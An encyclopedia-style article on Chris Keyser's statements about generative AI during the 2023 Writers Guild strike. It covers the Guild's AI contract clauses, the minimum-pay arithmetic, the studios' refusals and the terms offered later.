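# Chris Keyser on artificial intelligence during the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike

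## Chris Keyser, the strike and the Guild's first AI proposal

Chris Keyser is an American television writer who co-chaired the Negotiating Committee of the Writers Guild of America (WGA, or the Guild) during its 148-day strike against the Hollywood studios in 2023. Writers struck mainly over pay and working conditions, which had worsened as film and television moved to streaming. They also struck over generative AI, which is software such as ChatGPT that is trained on large amounts of existing work to produce text or other content.

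Keyser and Amy Lippman created *Party of Five*, a family drama that ran on Fox from 1994 to 2000. He later created *The Society* for Netflix and ran the HBO series *Julia*. Before working in television, he was president of Harvard's debate council, practised law and wrote speeches for politicians. He was president of the Guild's western branch from 2011 to 2015, and in 2023 he co-chaired the Negotiating Committee with David A. Goodman, another former president. The screenwriter John August, who sat on the same committee, introduced Keyser on the podcast *Scriptnotes* as its "chief orator". Keyser wrote and delivered the long speeches explaining to members what the committee wanted and why.

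### Who bargained with whom

The Guild is two allied unions, West and East, with about 11,500 members in total. They bargain together, usually every three years, over the Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA). This contract sets minimum pay for a script or a week of writing, the rules for screen credit, and residuals, which are payments to writers when companies reuse their work after its first showing. A writer with a good agent can get more than the MBA minimum.

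The Writers Guild of America negotiates with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios and streaming companies. The Guild's strike announcement, *WGA on Strike* (2023), named Netflix, Amazon, Apple, Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery, NBC Universal, Paramount and Sony. Ellen Stutzman, a Guild staff member, was the Guild's chief negotiator. Keyser, Goodman and 22 other writers made up the committee that bargained alongside her.

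Members approved the Guild's list of demands in March with 98.4% of the vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Writers Guild members nearly unanimous in approving bargaining demands* (2023). Talks opened on March 20. In April, after little progress, 97.85% of voting members authorised a strike. The committee rejected the AMPTP's last offer on May 1, the day the old contract expired, and the strike began just after midnight Pacific time on May 2. The Writers Guild of America's *Updates* (2023) dates the companies' first counteroffer to August 11, after 102 days. The two sides reached a tentative agreement on September 24. The strike ended on September 27, and on October 9 the Guild announced that 99% of voting members had ratified the new contract.

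### The opening proposal, clause by clause

The Guild's position on AI began as a single line in its February 2023 "pattern of demands", the statement of objectives it must put to a vote of the members before each round of talks. TheWrap's *Writers Guild Presents Pattern of Demands for Studio Contract to Members* printed the line: "Regulate use of material produced using artificial intelligence or similar technologies". It did not specify what the regulation would be.

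By May 1, the Guild's AI proposal had three clauses. The Writers Guild of America's *WGA Negotiations* (2023), a two-page sheet published as the strike began, set the Guild's proposals beside the AMPTP's answers. The Guild proposed that on projects under the MBA, AI "can't write or rewrite literary material", that companies could not treat AI output as source material, and that they could not train AI on anything written under the contract. The AMPTP rejected all three clauses and offered annual meetings about technology instead.

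"Literary material" is the contract's term for what a writer gets paid and credited for writing, such as a story, a treatment (a prose outline of a film) or a screenplay. Geisinger (2023) explained in *Writers Guild of America proposal to allow AI in script writing* that literary material is by definition the product of a writer, so software that cannot produce it cannot be a writer. If a studio has a chatbot draft a screenplay and then hires a person to fix it, and the draft counts as literary material, that person is the second writer on the project and has a weaker claim to credit. Under the Guild's clause, the person would be the first writer. The ban on rewriting covered the reverse case, in which a studio runs a writer's draft through software instead of paying someone for another pass.

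Source material is an existing work that a script adapts, such as a novel, a play or a magazine article. A writer who invents the story and writes the script can get a "written by" credit, which brings full residuals. A writer who adapts someone else's story gets a "screenplay by" credit, which Geisinger said brings 75% of that amount. So a studio could in principle generate a few pages of story with a chatbot, hand them to a screenwriter and treat the job as an adaptation. On a film that would have paid $40,000 in residuals, the writer would lose $10,000. The second clause would have prevented this.

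The third clause concerned training, which means feeding existing scripts to an AI system so that it learns to produce similar material. Members of the committee called the danger the "Nora Ephron Problem", after the writer of *When Harry Met Sally* (August, 2023, *My history with AI*). A company could feed Ephron's screenplays into a system and get a "new" script in her voice. This clause was harder to ask for than the first two, which dealt with how a company makes a particular film or series, because it covered scripts that the studios had bought long ago and on which they usually hold the copyright. Keyser said in October that he had not understood this complication going in.

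The training clause also seems to have come late. The Guild set out its AI proposal in a Twitter thread on March 22, two days after talks opened. Dark Horizons' point-by-point summary, *WGA Takes Stance On A.I. Screenwriting*, includes the rules on source material, rewriting and credit but nothing on training. The Guild either added the clause during the six weeks of talks or had not yet made it public.

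The Guild posted that thread to calm the reaction to a *Variety* report that its proposal would let writers use ChatGPT without sharing credit or residuals. Other outlets took this as a surrender, and Gizmodo ran the headline *Writers Guild of America Considers Letting AI Write Hollywood Scripts*. The Guild replied that a studio could show a writer AI text as research, as it might show a Wikipedia article, but the text would have no part in the credits or in the chain of title, the record of who has owned the rights to a work. Companies could not assign writers AI material to adapt. *Variety* was not exactly wrong, since nothing in the proposal stopped a writer from choosing to use a chatbot. The proposal restricted what companies could do with a chatbot's output.

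Geisinger noticed at the time, though, that the proposal did not clearly cover a script with no human writer. Whether it did depends on how one reads "AI can't write literary material", a short summary on a bargaining sheet that could hardly settle the point. It may be a ban, which is how the Guild treated it in its thread when it wrote that software may not generate literary material under the contract. But August explained in May that AI output would not be "considered" literary material, which is a definition. On that second reading, a studio could agree that its chatbot's script was not literary material and then argue that the MBA did not cover it.

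August recalled in October that the opening proposal also did not require companies to tell writers when the material they were given was AI-generated. The Guild won that protection only in the final contract.

### A footnote to a fight about streaming

August was the committee member who had pushed to address AI. In August 2021 he saw a demonstration of Sudowrite, an AI tool for prose fiction, and his small software company invested in it. In June 2022 two podcasters showed him screenplay scenes they had made with an early version of OpenAI's GPT. The scenes were bad, but the pair said they were working with a producer who had signed the Guild's contract, and within weeks August called Guild staff to discuss who the writer of such a script would be. A committee of the western branch's board studied the question and recommended a proposal. It came up as an addition to the demands in November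 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and some members of the Negotiating Committee wondered if it was too early.

Greg Iwinski, a committee member from the eastern branch, gave a different account of the proposal's origin. In /Film's *Why The WGA Won't Budge On The Issue Of Robots Writing Screenplays*, he credits ordinary members, who approached the committee at each meeting and insisted that it raise AI with the studios. In the same article, the writer Beau Willimon recalls that AI was not in the pattern of demands at first. The list sent to members in February included it, so Willimon was either mistaken or thinking of an earlier draft. Iwinski's and August's accounts can both be true, since one line in a list of demands is a small commitment and pressure from members may well have turned it into a detailed proposal.

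The AI proposal was a small part of the Guild's agenda. In the February list, it came between a demand about exclusivity clauses and one about discrimination and harassment. On the May 1 sheet, it was the last of fifteen contested items, after items such as minimum pay, free rewrites, the size of writing staffs, streaming residuals and health contributions for writing teams. August said in October that AI had been "a tiny little footnote at the end" of the agenda, and he remembered colleagues asking whether they were really going to talk about it.

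Keyser's speech from those months is the best check on that memory. He gave it at the meetings that opened the campaign, first on February 4 to more than 300 captains, the volunteers who carry news between the leadership and the members. The Writers Guild of America (2023) reported that more than 3,000 people attended the meetings over three weeks. Keyser wrote the speech with notes from the whole committee, and the 22nd draft is public. *Member Rap 22.0* (Writers Guild of America, 2023) runs to 29 pages and does not mention AI.

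The speech is about streaming. Keyser drew on a survey that almost 7,000 members had answered, and he said repeatedly that the business, and writing with it, was broken. Streaming series had fewer episodes, so writers worked fewer weeks. Companies hired "mini rooms", small groups of writers who planned a season in perhaps ten weeks at minimum pay, after which their jobs ended. Screenwriters did rewrites for free while waiting for money they were owed. For television series he proposed higher weekly pay, stricter terms for mini rooms, guaranteed weeks of work, a minimum staff size and a limit on how long a writer could be kept working for one fee. He put the cost of the whole agenda at under 2% of the companies' annual revenue.

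Keyser's speech did not mention AI, but he told his audience that they were hearing "only part of" what the Guild would propose, and the written demands that month did include the line on AI. The script also doesn't include members' questions from the floor, where, by Iwinski's account, AI did come up. Still, the leadership used this speech to explain what a strike would be for, and through 22 drafts nobody got AI into it, though perhaps nobody tried. Keyser said in October that the committee "didn't quite know all the implications" of the technology at that stage.

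One passage in the speech resembles the argument for the AI clauses. The MBA did not require companies to hire any writing staff, and Keyser wanted it to set a minimum before companies switched to one or two supervisors and many freelancers. He said the minimum would not enlarge most existing staffs and called it "protection against an unacceptable future". He argued that customs that had once protected writers were disappearing and that the Guild had to turn them into rules. Having only people write scripts was a custom of the same kind, though Keyser did not say so in the speech.

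### What survives of Keyser's words

Keyser made statements both before and after the 2023 settlement, and the date matters because by October he knew the outcome. Before the strike, he gave the February and March speech and another ahead of the April strike vote. During the strike, he spoke at the Shrine Auditorium in Los Angeles on May 3, appeared in Guild videos of June 2, July 26 and September 4, and talked to the press in interviews and on picket lines. *Storytelling and the Strike*, the *Scriptnotes* interview cited as August (2023), came out on October 10, the day after ratification, and a closing video followed on October 11. Both look back on the strike. The interview is Keyser's fullest account of how AI entered the dispute, but he and his interviewer were both members of the winning committee, and neither had much reason to dwell on what the Guild had failed to get.

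Keyser's views on AI are least documented in the early weeks of the strike, and no remark by him on the subject from early May 2023 has come to light. *WGA Rocks the Shrine* (2023), the Writers Guild of America's account of the Shrine meeting, quotes him on the studios' offer and the need for endurance. The strike announcement of May 1 accuses the companies of "stonewalling" on AI, but Keyser signed it with the rest of the committee, so the word is theirs jointly. John August has said that he did a lot of the Guild's press on AI, so a strong line about the technology from that spring is at least as likely to be his as Keyser's.

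By the end of the summer, AI was an established part of Keyser's message to members. In the Labor Day video of September 4, quoted in Movieguide's *WGA Leader Reiterates Union's Concerns in Special Labor Day Message*, he listed six issues that he said everyone now knew by heart. "The threat of AI" was fifth, and he called each issue existential for some or all writers.

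## How Keyser described the threat of AI to writers' work, pay and credit

About a hundred days into the strike, Keyser was asked in an interview on *TV's Top 5*, a podcast from The Hollywood Reporter, what the Guild might concede to restart talks. He said the companies were free to suggest their own solutions to the problems on the table, but he would not promise that every issue was "infinitely flexible". He gave AI as an example, saying the Guild had to be careful about the wording "to make sure that AI does not have the power to replace writers."

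This is Keyser's plainest known remark about AI from the strike itself, though it is only one sentence and he did not say how the replacement would happen. But by his own count the Guild had "five or so" broad areas to bargain over, and he chose AI as his example of where flexibility might end. AI was the last contested item on the Guild's sheet in May.

The Guild's descriptions of his earlier strike videos don't mention AI, but they are only a few lines long, so he may still have talked about it in the videos. The Guild presents WGA's *Where We Are and Where We're Going* (2023), the June 2 video, as an update for members who were finding the uncertainty hard. Its description of WGA's *Writing Is Our Home* (2023), from July 26, is about the actors joining the strike and the failure of the AMPTP's strategy.

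In the Labor Day video of September 4, Keyser listed AI among six problems that he called existential "for some or all of us". The other five were falling pay, the mistreatment of screenwriters, missing protections for comedy-variety and quiz-show writers on streaming, the dismantling of writers' rooms, and streaming residuals that did not grow with a show's audience. He needed the qualifier "some or all" because some of these problems affected only one group of writers. He did not say which applied to AI.

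By then the AMPTP had offered language saying that generative AI is not a writer and that its output is not literary material, according to 404 Media's *Disney and Netflix Concede AI Is Not a Person or a Writer*. Keyser still kept AI on the list. Movieguide reported that he said in the same video that the Guild would not accept contract language with "a one-to-one ratio of promises to loopholes". In another passage, quoted by the World Socialist Web Site, he warned members against returning to work that could soon disappear. Both remarks were about the whole list, but they fit AI at least as well as anything else on it.

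### "Very few writers and a machine"

In October, Keyser explained more fully to August what AI had added to the Guild's case. The leadership had gone into 2023 with a long list of demands and no slogan, though members at the early meetings kept asking for one. The closest Keyser had was a line about putting money back in writers' pockets and power back in their hands. He said AI helped unify these demands. The Guild was already arguing that the companies' drive for efficiency would put writers out of work. With AI, companies could take creative work spread among "a reasonable number of writers" and give it to "very few writers and a machine".

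Keyser described a writers' room with one or two people left in it. He had warned in February that television was heading that way even without AI. AI would let a company go further in the same direction.

If that was the danger, the Writers Guild of America's AI clauses could deal with only part of it, because they set no minimum number of writers. A studio could have obeyed all three clauses and still hired one writer, who chose to use ChatGPT, for a series that once employed six. The Guild's defence against that was a separate staffing proposal, which asked for one writer per episode on series of up to six episodes and one more for every two episodes after that, or seven writers for a season of eight. The AMPTP rejected this and made no counteroffer. Keyser said later that the numbers were an opening bid. A staffing rule for television would not have helped film screenwriters, who don't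 work in writers' rooms.

Keyser may have made the argument tidier in hindsight, but he did not invent it afterwards. In the first weeks of the strike, August told Vice, for *GPT-4 Can't Replace Striking TV Writers, But Studios Are Going to Try*, that the AI proposals had at first looked like outliers on a list that was otherwise about pay. The talks led him to think that the studios wanted to treat writers as gig workers, hiring them "one draft at a time", and saw AI as another way to do it. In the same article, Quinton Peeples, a screenwriter and producer, complained of a "laser focus on efficiency".

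Keyser also told August that AI "linked us to labor across America", because workers everywhere worried that a machine could replace them. "Maybe not everybody," he added, "although maybe everybody should." Some anecdotal evidence supports this. August recalled that journalists had stopped recording to tell him the same thing was happening in their industry. Kelly Yang, a novelist outside the Guild, urged other authors to put a ban on AI training in their contracts, and wrote that a Guild victory on source material might be the best protection authors would get. Guild leaders had told members at the start not to worry about public opinion. Keyser conceded in October that outside support, above all from other unions in the industry, had been critical, though AI was only one of the reasons for it.

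### What a rewrite pays

On May 17, at a US Copyright Office session, August said the Guild wanted to stop employers from using AI to lower writers' pay, deprive them of credit and, "in the most extreme case", do without them. Keyser's known remarks are about employers doing without writers, entirely or in part. It was August, other members and the Guild itself who argued that AI could also hurt writers who still had jobs, by lowering their pay or depriving them of credit.

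A company could use a chatbot to generate a rough screenplay, then hire a writer and call the job a rewrite, for which the minimum fee is far lower than for writing a screenplay. It could also call the draft source material, as in Geisinger's example, and so reduce the writer's credit. Coyle (2023), in *A.I. is one of the main reasons that Hollywood writers are on strike*, reported that the rewrite scenario was a common fear on the picket lines. According to the WGA's guide for members, *Artificial Intelligence*, whether the draft counts as "assigned material" affects the fee, and whether it counts as source material affects the credit. A company could therefore try to reduce either one without the other.

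The last minimums before the strike, from WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2021), ran until the old contract expired on May 1, 2023. For feature films they were:

| Job | Film costing under $5 million | Film costing $5 million or more |
|---|---|---|
| Original screenplay, with treatment | $81,220 | $152,461 |
| Screenplay from existing material, with treatment | $71,061 | $132,149 |
| Rewrite of a screenplay | $26,646 | $40,622 |

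On a film with a budget of $20 million, a writer who invents the story and writes the script earns at least $152,461, in three instalments for the treatment, the first draft and the final draft. If the company starts from a chatbot's script and pays the same writer for one rewrite, the minimum is $40,622, or about 27% of that. The company saves $111,839 on the fee. Employers also paid 23.25% on top of a writer's fee into the Guild's pension, health and parental leave funds, and that contribution falls from about $35,400 to about $9,400. Keyser warned on Labor Day of a system that "bankrupts our health and pension plan". He wasn't speaking of AI in particular, but a shift from full scripts to rewrites would have that effect.

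The writer would also receive less in residuals. Credited film writers receive 1.2% of what the distributor takes in from television and most streaming. Geisinger's example uses residuals of $40,000, which would require receipts of about $3.3 million. A writer with only an adaptation credit would get $30,000 of that $40,000. The writer's fee and residuals together would come to $70,622 instead of $192,461.

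Most of that loss comes from the rewrite fee. If the company claimed only that the chatbot had supplied a story, and hired the writer for a full screenplay based on it, the fee would drop to $132,149, a loss of $20,312. All of these figures are minimums, and an established writer would negotiate more in either case.

It is unclear whether the old contract allowed any of this. In a May 4 statement, the AMPTP pointed out that the contract already defined a writer as a person, so AI-generated material could not receive a writing credit. That was a fair answer to the concern that AI would be credited as a writer, but it did not address the example above, in which the company seeks no credit for the software and only wants to pay the human writer less.

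The lower fee for rewriting AI text is easier to defend when the draft is good. If the draft is bad enough, the writer does nearly the whole job for about a quarter of the money. The screenwriter C. Robert Cargill, whom Vice quoted, expected to be underpaid for turning AI text into "something we could have done better from the start".

### If AI does the job better

Techdirt's *The Writers' Strike Makes Sense; Their Demands About AI, However, Do Not*, published in May 2023, made the bluntest case against the Guild's position, starting from that second possibility. It supported the strike on pay but called the Guild "dead wrong" about AI. The author said that the groundwork for a screenplay, such as the synopsis, the treatment and the main story beats, took two to twelve weeks by hand and three minutes with ChatGPT. The author compared the Guild to the British print unions that went on strike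 in 1986 against desktop computers, and argued that writers should lose their jobs if AI could do those jobs better. The article ended with a complaint that the union would not let its members use the tool.

That last complaint was mistaken, since the Guild's proposal left writers free to use chatbots. Even the AMPTP acknowledged this in its May 4 statement, which objected that writers wanted to use AI "without changing how credits are determined". Michael Winship, president of the Guild's eastern branch, told Coyle the same week that "we're not totally against AI". After the strike, August (2023) likewise said in *Speaking to the FTC about generative AI* that AI could assist creative workers, but only with their consent.

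The Guild's dispute with the companies was largely about who would keep the savings. Under its proposal, a writer who used ChatGPT to speed up a treatment would still have collected the full minimum, $60,932 on the larger film. Writers feared an arrangement in which the studio would keep the difference. Keyser's best reply to Techdirt is along these lines. In the August interview he told the companies that writers are "the way in which you create value", and that they wanted a fair enough share of it to survive in the business.

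A reader who commented on the article made an argument close to the one Keyser would make in October. The reader said studios already hired half a dozen writers for four weeks and then left the showrunner, the writer in charge of a series, to write the scripts alone. The reader predicted that with AI, studios would hire the six writers for two weeks to think up prompts.

According to the article, writers had one protection, which was that AI-generated text had no copyright and no studio would spend millions on a script it couldn't own. This protection is weaker than it looks, because a studio that pays a person to rewrite the text can claim some human authorship. That gives the studio a reason to keep a writer on the job, but not to pay for a full script.

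None of this fully answers Techdirt's central claim. Keyser's remarks give no reason why a studio or an audience should prefer human scripts if software wrote better ones, beyond his evident belief that creativity is better when more people share in it. Many strikers rejected that premise. Danny Strong, the creator of *Dopesick*, told Coyle that ChatGPT was "a terrible writer", though he allowed that this could change. That answer depended on chatbots writing as badly as they did in spring 2023. Keyser's argument about jobs holds up better, because companies would need fewer writers as the software improved.

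### Existential threats from creative partners

The socialist site WSWS attacked Keyser for saying, near the end of the Labor Day video, that writers had never been the companies' enemies and were "their creative partners, first and foremost". WSWS argued that nobody who believed the threats were existential could offer to be partners with "utterly ruthless, predatory giants" such as Amazon and Disney. It concluded that Guild officials talked about the crisis only in order to betray the strike. It wanted committees of ordinary workers to take over and fight for demands including a ban on any AI that affected writers' or actors' jobs.

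Keyser had in effect replied a month earlier, when he told the companies on the strike's hundredth day that "we are your allies" and followed it with the point about value. Screenwriters need someone to produce what they write, and they may have to go back to an employer that threatens their livelihood, so it is consistent to call the threat existential and the company a partner. In the same interview he also called the hundred-day mark "an anniversary of shame" for the AMPTP and told writers that there was "no mercy here". /Film's *Sorry AMPTP, Your PR Firm Is No Match For WGA's Chris Keyser* (2023) took the "creative partner" passage in the video as a sign of firmness, because Keyser joined it to a demand that the companies offer more.

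Keyser also spoke openly about the Guild's tactics. In the October interview he recalled that David Young, the Guild's former chief negotiator, used to say that you first make war and then make peace, and have to do both equally well. Keyser explained that the Guild made the AMPTP its villain partly to spare the company heads, whom it would need as partners to reach a settlement. This is unlikely to have reassured WSWS, whose demand for a ban does highlight that the Guild never asked for a rule against using AI to cut the number of jobs.

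### Did the Guild overhype AI?

"We didn't overhype AI," Keyser told August in October. He said the Guild had not tried to make it "more of a nightmare than it was", and that members and the wider world had come to fear it intuitively. A moment earlier he had called AI "a gift in some ways" because it made the Guild's story stronger. Keyser had benefited from the fear, so he had good reason to remember it as spontaneous.

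Keyser's own statements still bear him out. He left AI out of his February speech, put it fifth of six on Labor Day and hedged the word "existential". August, who spoke about AI much more, described the end of writing jobs as the extreme case. Adam Conover, who sat on both the western branch's board and the Negotiating Committee, was more dismissive. In Rolling Stone UK's *Why Striking Hollywood Writers Fear an AI Future*, he called AI writing in Hollywood "a fad that's going to disappear in a year and a half". It did not disappear, and the Guild bargained over AI again in 2026.

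Deric Hughes, another member of the same board, was far more alarmed. Haddon, in *Why AI Is the Most Important Issue in the Writers' Strike*, quoted him just over a week into the strike as saying that AI could "eliminate the Guild as we know it in three years' time". Three years later the Guild was still negotiating contracts, and Hughes now co-chairs its AI Advisory Committee. Guild staff gave board members talking points during the strike, and Keyser was proud of how well everyone kept to them. But Conover and Hughes plainly weren't using the same talking points about how frightening AI was, which makes it hard to believe there was a coordinated scare campaign.

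## How Keyser answered the studios' refusal to bargain over AI

Keyser thought the companies had done more than the Guild to make writers fear AI. "They made us afraid of it in ways that we hadn't been before," he told August in October 2023. August had just recalled that when the strike began, the leadership told members the companies would not even talk about AI.

### Annual meetings

On its two-page sheet of May 1, the Writers Guild of America summarized the companies' answer on AI: "Rejected our proposal. Countered by offering annual meetings to discuss advancements in technology." This was slightly more than writers got on seven other proposals, including minimum staffing, weekly pay for screenwriters and residuals tied to viewership, where the Guild wrote that the companies had refused to make any counteroffer.

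Keyser's only comment on AI that night was about the refusal. In a phone interview shortly after the talks broke down, he listed things the companies would not discuss and told Deadline (2023), "They won't talk to us about AI." The companies had offered annual talks about AI, so this was wrong if taken literally, but Keyser meant that they would not bargain over it. He said they had offered to discuss the subjects they wanted to if the Guild dropped everything else.

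The meetings would have been worth little to the Guild, because it could not have threatened to strike until the next contract talks. In October, Keyser also described a drawback to waiting. When the Guild leaves a problem alone for a few rounds of talks, he said, the AMPTP replies that the contract is "mature" on that point and that writers have been fine with it. Eric Heisserer, who wrote *Bird Box* and sat on the committee, joked in Inquirer's *Hollywood scribes up in arms over tapping AI as writers* that it was nice of the companies to offer a meeting "about how they're exploiting it against us".

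The companies gave their reasons on May 4, in the AMPTP's *Read the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producer Positions* (2023). They said AI raised "hard, important creative and legal questions for everyone". For example, they argued that writers wanted to use AI, which complicated credit because nobody can copyright AI material. They concluded that the subject needed "a lot more discussion", which they had promised.

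The uncertainty was real, and the Guild shared it. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Coyle (2023), in *ChatGPT is the ‘terrifying’ subtext of the writers’ strike*, that the Guild was having to "imagine lots of different possible futures". But uncertainty can also be a reason to act early, as Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute argued to Shah (2023), in *The Writers Strike Is Taking a Stand on AI*, because AI tools are hard to get rid of once institutions have adopted them.

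### Why the list mattered

Keyser told August that the day the Guild released the two-page sheet was "one of the most important days of the entire process". The Guild had to show people exactly what it was asking for because it had no single cause like the one in 2007, when it could say it was striking for jurisdiction over the internet. August had thought the staff made the sheet for internal use, but Keyser believed the staff had planned to publish it, and he couldn't remember any debate.

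The sheet also ended one of the leadership's worries. Before the deadline, Keyser had warned the committee to prepare for an offer that would be hard to either accept or refuse. Such an offer could have split the members, but the companies never made one. Keyser said they were so far from anything "even plausible" that simply setting out the two positions gave the Guild "a lot of power" going into the strike.

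Publishing the sheet also meant that Keyser and his colleagues had to spend the next two months explaining its staffing numbers to their own members. He thought the honesty was well worth the effort.

The sheet was especially useful on AI because readers could compare three proposed rules with an offer of yearly meetings without knowing anything about residuals or the technology. According to August, the refusal "signaled that they were looking to do things with AI", and the issue became a flashpoint. Keyser had made a broader version of this argument in the first week of the strike. In remarks to Deadline quoted in Film Stories' *First details of WGA strike deadlock emerge*, he said the companies "would not discuss AI" and that you could tell where they saw the future from what they wouldn't talk about. He said they had agreed to things they could easily absorb or might never have to pay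 for.

### What the refusal proves

Keyser's test is unreliable because the companies refused to discuss so many proposals. For example, they made no counteroffer on health and pension contributions for writing teams. That refusal is weak evidence of how they saw the future, since they may simply not have wanted to pay.

Keyser later explained the refusal to August as part of the AMPTP's usual strategy, which was to push the writers aside, settle with the directors and then the actors, and come back when the writers were alone. If he was right, the AMPTP would probably have rejected the AI clauses whatever its members meant to do with the technology.

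Some executives made the suspicion easier to believe. At a conference in Beverly Hills that week, according to the Inquirer, the producer Todd Lieberman predicted a good AI-written film within three years. Rob Wade, the chief executive of Fox Entertainment, said AI would be able to do "absolutely all of these things", including writing scripts. But neither was speaking for the AMPTP, and Fox was not one of the eight companies the Guild had said it was negotiating with.

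Uncertainty about AI is a better excuse for refusing some of the clauses than others. A studio that didn't know what AI would be worth had good reason not to give up training AI on scripts it owned. It had much less reason to refuse to say that AI output was not literary material, because the AMPTP argued three days later that only a person could be a writer under the existing contract. The companies would have given up almost nothing by putting that in writing in May. Their refusal suggests they wanted to keep their options open, and writers were right to worry about that, but it isn't evidence that the companies had already decided to replace them.

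### "Five different ways for you to die"

In August, around the strike's hundredth day, Keyser told The Hollywood Reporter that the solutions were negotiable. The companies could suggest their own formula for residuals that rose with a show's success, for example, but they could not choose which problems to solve. He imagined a company telling writers that "there are like five different ways for you to die" and offering to save them from three.

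Keyser set one condition, that AI should not have the power to replace writers. The studios' offer of annual meetings was unacceptable because it left the whole problem of AI in place. In principle, the Guild could accept different wording for its three clauses, as long as the result met Keyser's condition.

The rule also dealt with a weakness in the Guild's position. Keyser told August that a long list of demands is risky because the other side will look for the point at which members would stop fighting for what is left. The companies might have offered good money and a little on staffing, for instance, and bet that nobody would stay on strike over AI. That bet was pointless if the Guild would not give up any of its main issues, including AI. The drawback was that a few generous concessions could not end the strike, and writers were going without income while it lasted.

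SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, was granting waivers that let certain productions go ahead during its own strike. The interviewers asked Keyser whether the Guild would grant one to a company that accepted minimum staffing, health insurance and suitable AI language. "We're not granting waivers," Keyser said. He said the Guild had granted them in 2007–08 and that this had "led to complications". But he said the Guild would make a full deal with "a meaningful player" that wanted one.

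The two answers are consistent. A waiver would have eased the pressure on one company to settle by letting it go back to work during the dispute, whereas a full contract with a big studio would have put pressure on all the others. According to the WGA's *The AMPTP Playbook Won't Work* (2023), Hollywood unions used to pick one employer, get a good deal and make the other studios follow, and the companies formed the AMPTP in the 1980s to stop this. Keyser thought the companies' interests differed enough for it to work again. He said Apple could survive without making any television, while Warner Bros. Discovery "would disappear".

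In the WGA's *Negotiations Update 9-8-23* (2023), the committee publicly offered to negotiate with one or more major studios outside the AMPTP. It reported, without naming anyone, that on every issue at least one executive from a traditional studio had privately said the company could accommodate the Guild. The companies replied that they were united, and the Guild eventually settled with all of them together.

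### The directors' deal

The directors settled first, as the Writers Guild had expected. Late on June 3, the Directors Guild of America (DGA) reached a tentative agreement with the AMPTP covering its 19,000 members. The DGA called the AI clause "groundbreaking" and said it confirmed that AI is not a person and that generative AI cannot replace the duties its members perform. TheWrap's *DGA Wins AI Protections, Bans Live Ammo on Set* gave fuller terms, which were more modest. Employers could not use generative AI for creative elements without consulting the director or other employees covered by the contract, and the union would meet the studios twice a year to discuss AI.

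Consultation is a weak protection, because a studio can consult a director and then do what it likes. A similar clause for writers would not have settled what a writer earns for rewriting a chatbot's draft. But the directors' deal undercut the AMPTP's May 4 position that AI needed a lot more discussion, since within a month the companies had agreed to a rule on AI with another union. That rule was probably easier to agree to, because chatbots could already write scripts of a sort but could not run a film set.

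Keyser reacted mildly on the picket line, saying the Guild had expected the directors to make a deal. He told August that the leadership had warned members months earlier so that there would be "no fracture" when it happened. The committee's joint message, the WGA's *Onward* (2023), congratulated the directors, declined to comment on their terms and said the Guild's positions had not changed since May 1.

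Keyser was firmer in August, when the companies wanted the main terms of the directors' deal to apply to the other unions as well. "The DGA doesn't get to make our deal," he told The Hollywood Reporter. He cited success-based residuals as an example of what the deal lacked, and did not mention its AI clause. In October, John August called the directors' AI language "really insufficient" and said it had angered writers. He also thought the directors had shown no interest in AI until the companies' refusal to discuss it with writers made it an issue.

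### The meeting of August 4

On August 4, Ellen Stutzman and Tony Segall met for the Guild with Carol Lombardini, the AMPTP's president, and her staff to discuss restarting talks. The Guild did not list Keyser among the negotiators present. According to the WGA's *Negotiations Update* (2023), Lombardini said the directors' deal would apply on pattern issues. The companies were willing to raise a few television minimums and "willing to talk about AI", but not about writers' rooms or success-based residuals.

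By then the companies had given up the refusal to bargain over AI that Keyser had complained about in May, but under his rule that wasn't enough to restart talks. Keyser told The Hollywood Reporter that at the meeting, Lombardini said they would talk about some things and Stutzman said they would have to talk about everything. Keyser called it a "stutter step" and said it was not worth much worry. Both accounts come from the Guild's side, and the AMPTP did not comment on Keyser's.

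### The August offer

The AMPTP delivered a 69-page counteroffer on August 11. On August 22, four chief executives met the Guild's negotiators, who told members afterwards they had sat through a "lecture" on how good the offer was, according to the Los Angeles Times' *False starts, secret talks*. The AMPTP published the terms about 20 minutes after the meeting ended.

The AMPTP (2023) had changed its position on AI considerably. Text produced by generative AI would not count as literary material. If a company gave a writer an unpublished AI screenplay to rewrite, it would have to pay the fee for a full screenplay, not for a rewrite. The AI text would not count as source material, so it could not reduce the writer's credit. It also would not disqualify the writer from "separated rights", which are rights that the writer of an original story can keep, such as the right to publish it as a book.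 The company would have to say that the text came from AI, and it could not require writers to use AI.

These terms would have prevented most of the losses of pay and credit that writers had feared in May. The AMPTP pointed out that the terms gave writers more protection against an AI draft than against a script bought from a British writer working outside the contract. That was a reasonable point about the contract, but a studio has to pay a British writer, unlike an AI.

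But the companies had accepted only a definition of literary material, not a ban on AI scripts. The rules on pay and credit applied once a company gave AI text to a writer, so they would do little for writers it never hired. They also did not limit AI training.

The committee replied in the WGA's *Negotiations Update 8-24-23* (2023). It acknowledged "real discussions" and movement on AI but said "we are not yet where we need to be", citing only the studios' refusal to regulate training on writers' work. It restated Keyser's rule in stronger terms, writing that members had not struck for nearly four months "to half-save ourselves". The committee made this statement jointly, and Keyser's own known comments on the offer were more general. He said in the Labor Day video that the companies would have to "offer more, than they usually do".

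The AMPTP thought the Guild was stalling. In a statement that MyNewsLA dates to Friday, September 8, the AMPTP (2023) said the two sides were "close" on AI and that the Guild had not answered its request to identify "any remaining holes." It said it had also sent a revised AI proposal on August 17, a day after receiving details of the Guild's. The Guild may not have replied at the bargaining table, but it had publicly named AI training as a hole two weeks earlier. On the same Friday, the Guild told members that the companies had not moved from their August 11 proposal. That is hard to reconcile with the August 17 revision unless the Guild thought the changes were too small to count.

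### "A huge mistake"

Fortune (2023) reported that no issue had resonated more than AI by the end of the strike. In October, Keyser told August that AI had been "a gift in some ways" and called the episode "a huge mistake on the companies' part". August agreed, and thought AI would not have become a flashpoint if the companies had dealt with it early or "at least not ignored us completely".

Keyser also said the companies' refusal to bargain over AI had "required us to dive into it", and that the months of extra work had made the Guild's AI proposals much more sophisticated.

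Keyser was admitting that the Guild did not make AI central to the strike by itself. He wasn't saying that the fear was fake. In the spring he had treated the companies' silence as a clue to their plans, but by October he was calling it a blunder. Both could be true if the companies had plans and handled them badly, but a blunder fits better with companies that had not thought hard about AI and were turning down nearly everything new. If they had offered in April even the definition they offered in August, AI might have stayed at the bottom of the Guild's list.

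## How Keyser explained the AI terms that ended the strike

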